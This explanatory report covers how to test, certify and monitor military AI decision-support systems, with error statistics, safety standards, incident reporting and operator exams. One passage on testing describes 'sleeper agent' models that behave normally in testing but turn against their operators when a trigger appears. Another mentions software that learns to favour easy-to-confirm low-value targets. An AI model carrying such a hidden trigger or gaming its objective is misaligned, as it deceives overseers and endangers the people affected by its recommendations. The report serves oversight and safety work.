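A common argument for judging machines more strictly than people is that one fault can repeat across many decisions. Suppose 100 headquarters each classify one boat a day. If their officers make independent mistakes 5% of the time, they mislabel about five boats a day, and very rarely more than 15. If all 100 headquarters instead use one model that mislabels every boat on 5% of days, perhaps when it rains, the average is still five a day, but most days have no errors and a few have 100.

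A hundred wrongful attacks in one day could do much more than 20 times the harm of five, for example by bringing another country into the war. An opponent who discovers the flaw causing these attacks can also exploit it.

On the other hand, a repeated fault is easier to notice than 100 unrelated ones, and developers can fix it everywhere with one update, whereas an officer who learns from a mistake improves only one headquarters. People can share faults too, as the Patriot crews did after the army trained them to trust their software. It therefore makes sense to be stricter about faults that could affect many decisions at once, whether they come from a model, a database or a training course. An isolated error, such as a wrong label caused by dirt on one camera lens, is no worse because a machine made it.

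### How many trials are enough?

Testers can't establish a low error rate with a short demonstration. If a system's true error rate is r and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets through n trials without an error is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a system makes no errors in 3,000 independent trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. If it makes one error, they need about 4,750 trials to support the same claim. They need about three million trials without an error to show a rate below one in a million.

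A computer can quickly test a classifier on 3,000 images if the right answer for each is known. Testing a man-machine system takes much longer. At an hour per problem, as in DASH-3, a crew would need 3,000 hours to work through 3,000 problems, and judges would then have to agree on which plans were bad.

The trials also need to include enough armed boats. If 1% of 3,000 vessels are armed, the test includes only 30 armed boats. Even a classifier that finds all 30 could miss more than 9% of armed boats in general. Testers can add more armed boats, but they must then recalculate the share of flags that are correct for the waters where the navy will use the software.

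Test conditions cause a similar problem. If it rained in 150 of the 3,000 trials and the system made no errors, the test shows only that its error rate in rain is probably below 2%. A navy that moves the system to a rainier coast can no longer rely on the figure of 1 in 1,000. 3,000 video frames from ten flights also amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent trials, because neighbouring frames show the same boats in the same light.

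Developers can also weaken the evidence by accident. If they adjust the software after a failure and rerun it on the same cases, it may pass because they have fitted it to those cases. JSP 936 requires separate data for training, testing and independent verification, and says teams should collect the verification data separately where possible. After an update, developers must check old behaviour as well as new, because retraining can make a model worse at things it used to do well.

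Even a very large test can miss sabotage by an opponent. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally in testing but act against their operators when a particular trigger appears. If none of the 3,000 trials contains the trigger, the testers won't see how the model responds to it.

### Where does a recommendation fit in MIL-STD-882E?

MIL-STD-882E gives American engineers a common way to rate the hazards of military systems. The standard was revised in September 2023, and its process covers hazards from AI, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety*, a guide to defence purchasing.

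The 2012 text divides severity into four categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently and totally disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. A marginal one could make someone miss a day of work or cost at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. Environmental damage has its own scale within the same categories.

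Probability has six levels: frequent, probable, occasional, remote, improbable and eliminated. Engineers combine the two ratings to get a risk level. A hazard that could kill is a high risk if its probability is occasional or higher, a serious risk if it is remote, and still a medium risk if it is improbable.

These ratings are crude for decisions about the use of force. The death of one fisherman and the deaths of a school full of children both count as catastrophic. "Improbable" generally means a probability of less than one in a million, but the standard defines that probability over the life of an item or a fleet. If decision-support software met the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, an error that occurs once in a million decisions would happen about every six weeks of continuous use.

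The standard also defines a mishap as involving unintentional harm. If read literally, this definition might not cover an attack on a mislabelled fishing boat, and neither might the 2012 directive's definition of an unintended engagement. That reading would defeat the purpose of a safety standard, since nobody intended to kill fishermen.

For software, MIL-STD-882E sets probability aside, because engineers can't estimate a program's failure rate from past data as they can for hardware. They combine severity with a "software control category", which measures how much control the software has and what else could stop a mistake. The result determines how thoroughly they must examine the software:

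| Control category | What the software does | Minimum work if a failure could kill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no chance for anyone to intervene safely | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows information on which an operator must act at once | The same |
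| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Needs someone or something else to complete a command, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | The same without the code analysis |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls equipment nor gives safety information | None |

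A system that only recommends can fall in category 3, which requires several independent safeguards. That category includes software that supplies "safety-critical" information for critical decisions, and information that could lead to a death is safety-critical. Category 4 seems to fit a system that only recommends, but its definition refers to "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps.

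An operator might count as one of those safeguards if they can look at a new image or phone the repair yard, but not if they can only reopen the database that gave the software wrong information. In the latter case, a system with no other safeguard doesn't meet the definition of category 3, even though a person approves every recommendation.

Categories 1 and 2 don't fit the wording perfectly either, because the software controls no equipment directly, but they fit what happens in practice. If nobody can detect a bad recommendation, approving it delays the action without making it safer, and the engineers should treat the software as if it gave the order. They needn't argue over which of the two categories applies to a hazard that could kill, because both require the same work. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022)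 describes the principle behind the categories, which is that software with more control over hazardous functions needs more effort to make it reliable.

Safety engineers should set the probability of a software error to 1 when no analysis supports a lower figure, according to a handbook quoted in a presentation to the NDIA, an American defence industry association. By the same logic, anyone writing a safety case should assume that operators catch no bad recommendations until somebody has measured how many they catch.

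MIL-STD-882E ranks procedures and training as the least effective kind of safeguard, below design changes, engineered safety features and warnings, and says that programmes should avoid relying on them alone for catastrophic or critical hazards. Engineers therefore can't solve the problem just by adding a rule that says "check every recommendation". Under this ranking, a design change such as making the software show a recent image beside each label would be a more effective safeguard than a procedure such as telling the lieutenant to be careful.

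A stricter category doesn't guarantee a safe system. If a programme skips the work required at the highest level, it has to record a high risk, and its manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk. Code analysis also reveals less about a trained model than about ordinary software, because most of the model's behaviour comes from its data. JSP 936 acknowledges that engineers often can't trace a requirement to the part of a trained model that meets it.

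*Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) describes how the Army's aviation and missile safety office is adapting its methods. A working group has also found 62 gaps in MIL-STD-882E, according to a 2024 presentation to the NDIA, and the Air Force may write a successor.

### What British and American rules require

JSP 936 explicitly covers software that develops courses of action. Teams must define performance targets for the conditions in which they will use the AI, and show that it meets them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. If AI supplements or replaces an existing method, they must consider whether the old targets are still acceptable, so the ministry doesn't automatically treat past human performance as good enough. If the remaining uncertainty about a system is too risky, they must not adopt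 AI.

The directive contains no error limit. That is reasonable for a document that covers both missile defence and personnel software, but it leaves each project team to set its own. A team under pressure to deliver may choose a limit that its system already meets.

The United States has no dedicated approval standard for military decision-support systems, and Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves them out. A Pentagon manual from December 2024 does cover operational testing of AI-enabled systems, in which ordinary users try a system under realistic conditions.

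The United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation, security requirements and periods for validating models. The team must also match the level of assessment to the risk of each use, so the same language model could need only a light test for drafting emails but a demanding one for ranking targets.

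The law set a deadline of June 1, 2026 for creating the team. The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the Pentagon must assess all its major AI systems by January 1, 2028. The team's leader is the chief digital and AI officer, whose office the Pentagon renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, according to Soldier Systems' *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

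A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year and is connected to an important information system. Maven easily has enough users, but a targeting tool that 20 people use in one headquarters doesn't, even if it influences more attacks than a planning tool with thousands of users. The team's guidelines may still apply to the targeting tool, but the duty to assess every major system by 2028 would not.

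Section 1533 also doesn't require the Pentagon to fix a system that performs badly or stop using it, though the Pentagon must brief Congress on its progress. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to fund more testing before the framework is ready. This seems sensible, since the assessments aren't due until nearly two years after American forces used Maven in the opening strikes on Iran.

### Monitoring, incident reports and withdrawal

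Approval is based on how a system performed before its users, data and opponents changed. JSP 936 therefore says that monitoring of the AI's performance and the conditions around it "must" continue. The directive uses the weaker word "should" for additional checks by a relevant expert on AI output that supports important or risky decisions.

Monitoring works best when someone has set a stopping rule in advance. Suppose a system's approved error rate is 1 in 1,000 and the staff find three errors in the first 200 recommendations. If the approved rate were correct, three or more errors would occur in only about one in 900 such samples. That is strong evidence that something has changed, and with a rule already written, a lieutenant doesn't have to persuade a busy commander to stop using the system.

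The staff still have to find out which recommendations were wrong. Incident reports can help, but in June 2026 the United States had no federal programme to monitor AI incidents comprehensively, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. A House subcommittee proposed one for the Pentagon in May, and MeriTalk reports that the House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that includes the proposal.

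The draft counts an event as an incident if an AI system causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, if it operates outside its approved limits, or if its performance becomes materially worse. That would cover near misses, but it might not cover a mistake like the one at Minab, because the known fault was in a database record. An armed force that wants to learn from such mistakes would do better to collect reports on the whole targeting process.

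The proposal would protect people who report in good faith, but it would protect contractors only from punishment "on the basis of that report alone". Operators who have approved a bad recommendation need to be confident that reporting it won't end their careers. CSET proposes that military units appoint a responsible AI officer to record both software flaws and user mistakes, much as the services already do for accidents.

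Incident reports include only errors that someone noticed. If the destroyer reaches the frigate in time, everyone will consider the plan a success, and no report will mention the missing tug. To find such errors, auditors must check the rejected options in a random sample of past recommendations against outside information.

Under JSP 936, if an operational system behaves outside acceptable bounds, the ministry must take it out of use until someone at the right level has reviewed it. That is easy with a tool that has a working replacement. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) lists manual operation among the ways to keep a system safe when it fails, but this requires people who still know how to do the work. Withdrawing a platform like Maven, which replaced several older systems, could also leave a headquarters without its main situational picture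 during a battle.

A commander could instead turn off only the function that has failed. CSET recommends that commanders specify the time, place and context in which their forces may use decision-support software. If the classifier mislabels boats in rain, the commander could turn off its labels in wet weather and keep the map, the radar plots and the fuel calculations. The software needs a separate switch for each function to allow this, so the armed force should ask for them when it buys the system.

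## What should operators be able to do, and how can that be tested?

People who supervise decision-support software must be able to recognise a bad recommendation and stop it from being acted on. Attending a course on AI doesn't prove that a lieutenant can do this late at night with a commander waiting. Most published proposals recommend more training, but only some include a test.

### What the rules require now

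In the United States, Directive 3000.09 requires training that teaches operators and commanders what a weapon's autonomous functions can and can't do in realistic conditions. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the directive doesn't cover decision-support software. American forces certify people for some steps in targeting, such as working out precise coordinates and estimating civilian casualties, but this certification tests whether analysts can do the work themselves, not whether they can supervise software that does it. No public American rule appears to require anyone to pass a test before reviewing an AI's recommendations.

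The closest thing to an international standard is the training clause of the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. It asks states to train the people who "use or approve the use of" military AI well enough to make "context-informed judgments" about using it. The word "approve" extends the clause to commanders who don't operate the systems themselves.

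The clause requires only that people "sufficiently" understand the system, and each state judges for itself what is sufficient. It sets no minimum training hours and requires no exam, so a single afternoon of slide presentations might be enough.

### What researchers have proposed

CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) contains the most detailed proposal for testing operators. Everyone who operates an AI-DSS would train through classroom work and practical experience, starting with study and experiments in safe settings. Operators involved in lethal decisions could also take demanding exams tailored to their role, and their unit commander would formally qualify those who passed. An early example, according to CSET, is a training programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government.

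An examiner from outside the unit would be better than the unit commander, because a commander who needs three qualified operators for every shift has a reason to pass weak candidates.

CSET also wants leaders to certify units, since individual qualifications don't show whether a unit can carry out a commander's intent with the software. These assessments would be frequent or even continuous because conditions keep changing. Units would log how they use the software and share performance figures with data scientists and testing experts. Each unit's responsible AI officer would record incidents, advise operators and pass on new research.

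In a later CSET brief, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recommend sending new decision-support tools to command centres during real operations, partly to build a community of experienced users faster. This is hard to reconcile with starting in safe settings. Operators learn a lot from real operations, but they often don't find out which recommendations were wrong, and a mistake can kill someone.

The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) is a toolkit that Ingvild Bode's team in Denmark developed with 49 contributors. It recommends continuous practice in cross-checking AI outputs, using scenarios that include ambiguous cases and outright failures, and updating the training whenever the software changes. It calls this training particularly vital for senior decision-makers, who might otherwise assume it is only for junior staff. The toolkit sets no pass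 mark and states that its practices are not legal obligations.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to teach operators, commanders and technical staff how these systems fail. For example, software might underestimate civilian harm because its users prefer low numbers. But an officer can know about this problem and still accept a low estimate, so a better test than awareness would be whether the officer asks for the estimate without revealing which strike they favour.

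| Measure | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training under Directive 3000.09 | Operators and commanders of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Required in the US, but mostly not for decision support |
| Training under the Political Declaration | Anyone who uses or approves military AI | A political commitment, not binding |
| CSET's exams and qualifications | Operators involved in lethal decisions | Proposed |
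| CSET's recurring certification | Units | Proposed |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways' training on failures | Operators, commanders and technical staff | Proposed |
| AutoPractices' continuous training | Everyone involved, from developers to commanders | Proposed as good practice |

### Lessons from Patriot crews

The US Army has already had to reconsider how it trains people to supervise a highly automated system. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the human side of the problem after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

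In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) criticises training that relies on drills, in which crews rehearse standard sequences until they can run them quickly. Drills teach a crew to work the console but give them little practice in judging when it is wrong. Hawley argues that automation raises the level of skill a crew needs, because people who spend most of their time watching must step in when something unusual happens. If a crew is poorly trained, an automated system is in effect fully automatic, even if the official procedure leaves the decision to the crew.

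An exam can repeat the mistake Hawley describes. If the lieutenant practises on twenty famous failures and the exam uses the same twenty, a high score may reflect only a good memory. Examiners need new cases each time, including some where the software is right about something that looks odd.

### Five abilities and how to test them

Proposals to improve "AI literacy" or "critical thinking" are easier to judge once someone describes a failing answer. A test for the lieutenant in the frigate case could cover five abilities.

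| Ability | Test | Failing answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the system's limits | Ask how often its boat labels will be right tonight, in rain | Quoting the figure from trials in clear weather |
| Checking a claim independently | Plant a false repair record for the tug | Opening the same database again |
| Spotting a missing option | Remove the best plan from the list | Choosing carefully among the remaining plans |
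| Working without the system | Switch it off halfway through the problem | Having no workable plan when the hour is up |
| Refusing or escalating | Have an officer play a commander who demands approval of a bad plan | Approving it and mentioning the doubt afterwards |

Operators who know the software's limits also know what it does when something breaks. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) discusses an armed drone that can finish its attack after losing contact with its operator. The operator needs to know whether a drone that loses its target will look for the same one or pick another. That drone is an autonomous weapon, but a similar question applies to the lieutenant's map. If the radar feed drops out, the software might delete the approaching boat, freeze it in place or keep moving it along its last course. A lieutenant who doesn't know which of these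 it does could mistake an estimated position for one the radar is still detecting.

The ability to notice missing options is probably the hardest of the five to test. Experts have to agree before the exam that the plan they removed was better than those left on the list. The exam also needs some complete lists, or candidates will learn to say that something is missing every time.

Operators should be able to work when part of the system fails, as well as when all of it does. A total failure is obvious, and people switch to paper. If only the vessel labels stop updating, the rest of the screen still looks normal, and the lieutenant has to notice the fault before deciding what to do by hand.

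Tests of refusal are likely to overstate operators' willingness to refuse, because a lieutenant who defies a pretend commander risks nothing and knows that the examiner may be looking for defiance. An armed force could learn more from its own records by checking how often operators in a unit have objected to real recommendations and what happened to those operators afterwards. If a unit has recorded 5,000 approvals and no objections, either its software is excellent or its operators are failing to object when they should.

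### What commanders and technical staff need

Commanders need to know what a briefing slide leaves out, even though they don't need to read radar plots. CSET gives the example of a language model that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer. CSET considers it irresponsible to give the same tool to a senior commander, who lacks the background to spot errors and missed warning signs. A more senior user can therefore be less able to check the output, despite having more power to act on it.

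An examiner could show a commander a slide with the destroyer at the top and a score of 0.80, to see whether the commander asks which plans the software removed. In another exercise, a lieutenant could raise a vague doubt ten minutes before the deadline. The commander would pass by finding out what the doubt was and whether the deadline could move. Commanders also decide where and when their staff may use the software, so they should be able to name conditions under which they would turn it off.

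Technical staff are responsible for faults that can't be seen in any single recommendation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe software that learns to favour low-value targets because they are easy to confirm. An operator who checked each of those targets would find every one correct. Somebody has to review a month of recommendations together to see that high-value targets are missing.

To test these staff, an examiner could secretly make a copy of the classifier less accurate in rain, or stop one database from updating. The examiner would then measure how long the staff took to notice, and how long after that the operators heard about it. The second delay matters because a correct warning is useless if it stays in the wrong tool, as the 2019 note about the school in Minab did.

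### A test with planted errors

Suppose an examiner gives the lieutenant 200 recommendations, of which 180 are sound and 20 contain planted errors. The lieutenant catches 18 of the 20, or 90%. With only 20 errors to catch, luck has a large effect on the score. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by Wilson's method, runs from about 70% to 97%, so in the long run the lieutenant might miss anywhere from about 3% to 30% of such errors.

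With a pass mark of 18, the test would wrongly fail nearly a third of operators who catch 90% of errors in the long run, and wrongly pass about one in eleven of those who catch only 75%.

If the lieutenant caught 90 of 100 planted errors in a longer test, the interval would narrow to between 83% and 94%. But with the same mix of sound and faulty recommendations, and five minutes for each, that test would take 83 hours. An armed force could spread it over a year of exercises, as long as the lieutenant's skill and the software didn't change much over that time.

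Units are easier to measure than individuals. If 30 operators each take the short test and together catch 540 of 600 errors, the interval for the group's detection rate is roughly 87% to 92%, or somewhat wider if some operators are much better than others. The Pentagon could therefore get a fairly precise figure for a whole headquarters while knowing little about any one person in it. To certify the unit, examiners should also follow some planted errors up the chain of command, because a lieutenant may catch an error but fail to persuade anyone.

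#### Counting rejected good advice

The catch rate alone rewards operators who reject everything. Examiners need to record two rates:

- the hit rate H, the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects
- the false-alarm rate F, the share of correct recommendations that the operator rejects

Psychologists combine them in a measure of how well a person tells good from bad:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

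The function z converts each rate into a position on the normal (bell) curve. If an operator rejects good and bad recommendations equally often, d′ is zero. Here are three invented operators who take the 200-item test:

| Operator | Errors caught, of 20 | Good advice rejected, of 180 | H | F | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 18 | 9 | 90% | 5% | 2.9 |
| Brook | 18 | 90 | 90% | 50% | 1.3 |
| Cole | 12 | 1 | 60% | 0.6% | 2.8 |

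Ames and Brook catch the same share of bad advice, but Brook does it by rejecting half of the good advice as well, and so needs to learn how to judge a plan. Cole catches far fewer errors than Ames but tells good advice from bad almost as well, so Cole probably needs permission or encouragement to object sooner. The West Point experiment on aircraft identification also counted both kinds of mistake, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice.

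Ames may not be the better operator in real use, where errors should be rarer than in a test. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, Ames will catch nine but also reject about 50 good ones. About 85% of Ames's objections will then be mistaken, and the commander may stop listening to them. Cole will catch only six of the wrong recommendations but will reject just five or six good ones, so about half of Cole's objections will be right. Ames is clearly preferable if an objection only means a phone call to the repair yard, but Cole might be preferable if it means letting a missile through.

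#### Making the test resemble the job

People are also worse at finding things that rarely appear. In an experiment published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, people searching images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. A lieutenant who knows that a tenth of the exam is wrong will search harder than one who hasn't seen an error in months.

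A headquarters could test operators partly the way airports test screeners. Airport software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags during ordinary shifts, and tells the screener afterwards that the weapon wasn't real. A headquarters could similarly plant errors among the AI's recommendations. An attack on a planted target would be a disaster, so the software would have to block any approval of a planted item before it reached a weapon or another headquarters. During heavy fighting, the staff should probably turn off the planted errors altogether, since checking them would take time away from real targets.

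The errors also have to resemble real ones, and examiners should report the results by type of error.

### What civilian rules offer

Air traffic control has a much stricter system than any of the military proposals. In the European Union, a controller's licence carries an endorsement for particular sectors or working positions, so a controller who qualifies at one can't automatically work at another. The endorsement lasts at most three years. To renew it, the controller must have worked a minimum number of hours, completed refresher training that includes emergencies, and passed a new assessment. Controllers may also need conversion training when their equipment or procedures change. If they doubt they can work safely, they must stop and tell their employer.

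An armed force could copy much of this by qualifying the lieutenant on one version of one tool for one kind of decision. Retraining after a change matters especially for software that vendors keep updating. Licensing all of Maven's 100,000 users this way would be impractical, but far fewer of them review recommendations to use force.

Hours on the job are weaker evidence of skill for targeting officers than for air traffic controllers, because targeting officers get so little feedback. Controllers handle real traffic every day, and radar records show when two aircraft came too close. A targeting officer may work for months without learning whether the software identified a building correctly. The military would therefore have to rely more on planted errors to test its operators.

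The EU's AI Act instead gives duties to the organisation that uses the system. If the system is high-risk, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and support them. The system's design must help them understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop it. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the Act allows exceptions.

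The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian systems, the EU moved to postpone the high-risk duties, which were originally due to take effect in August 2026. The Act also doesn't require an exam. Still, its inclusion of "authority" alongside competence and training is useful, because even a well-trained overseer can do little more than watch without authority.

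### When training isn't enough

Critics can fairly object that training is a poor substitute for fixing the system. A course can't give a lieutenant more time or better images, and an operator who isn't allowed to refuse a bad plan gains little from recognising it.

A simple calculation mostly supports the critics. Suppose an operator has the time and information to detect only 30% of errors and catches 60% of those, or 18% of all errors. Training the operator to catch 90% of the detectable errors would raise the overall catch rate to 27%. If the armed force instead provided enough time and independent information to make 80% of errors detectable, the rate would rise to 48% without extra training. Doing both would raise it to 72%.

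The numbers are invented, and a force that already gives its operators plenty of time and good data would gain more from training. A planted-error test can show whether a headquarters most needs training, time or better data. Examiners could give the same crew similar errors with one minute and with ten minutes to check, and with and without access to an outside source. If the crew catches 40% of the errors in one minute and 85% in ten, another training course is unlikely to be the best remedy.

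CSET recognises part of this problem, warning that faster software can lead organisations to pressure commanders to "do more with less". It recommends matching the speed and number of decisions to the risks. The AutoPractices toolkit goes further by including ways to slow down, override or deactivate a system, and by having several operators review a targeting decision. It also notes that choices made early in a system's development can leave commanders with less control than they think.

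To keep controllers from running short of time, air traffic managers limit how many aircraft may enter a sector in an hour and hold flights on the ground when the sector is full. A headquarters could likewise limit how many recommendations each qualified operator reviews in an hour. If an operator needs five minutes to review one properly, a cell of 20 can handle 240 an hour. Meeting the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour would take about 83 operators reviewing at once, or a lower standard of review.

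Qualification could make matters worse if it serves mainly to assign blame. After a bad strike, it would be easy to argue that a certified operator should have known better. A fair system would record the test conditions alongside the score. If an operator qualified with five minutes per recommendation and headquarters allowed only one, whoever set the pace is responsible for the difference.

Training is still useful, because more time doesn't help an operator who spends it rereading the same wrong record. For example, the Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, and expected this to require changes to the software and displays as well as to training.

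### Who would run the tests?

In the United States, the obvious office to develop a common standard is understaffed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's responsible AI work on October 14, 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO found the office overseeing this work had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the Pentagon's 2022 responsible AI plan were still incomplete.

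A council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO auditors that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing problem and give the council a formal charter.

The vacancies don't prove that operators lack training. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the central office supplies guidance and policy while the military services and defence agencies do most of the work, so a service could run an excellent course without central help. But someone would have to write and update a common exam with the same planted errors and pass marks across the services, and the seven vacancies make that harder.

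The Pentagon would also need to know whom to test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify its AI workforce or the positions that required AI skills. Even a complete list of AI specialists would probably leave out the lieutenant at the console and the commander reading the slide, who would also need to be tested.
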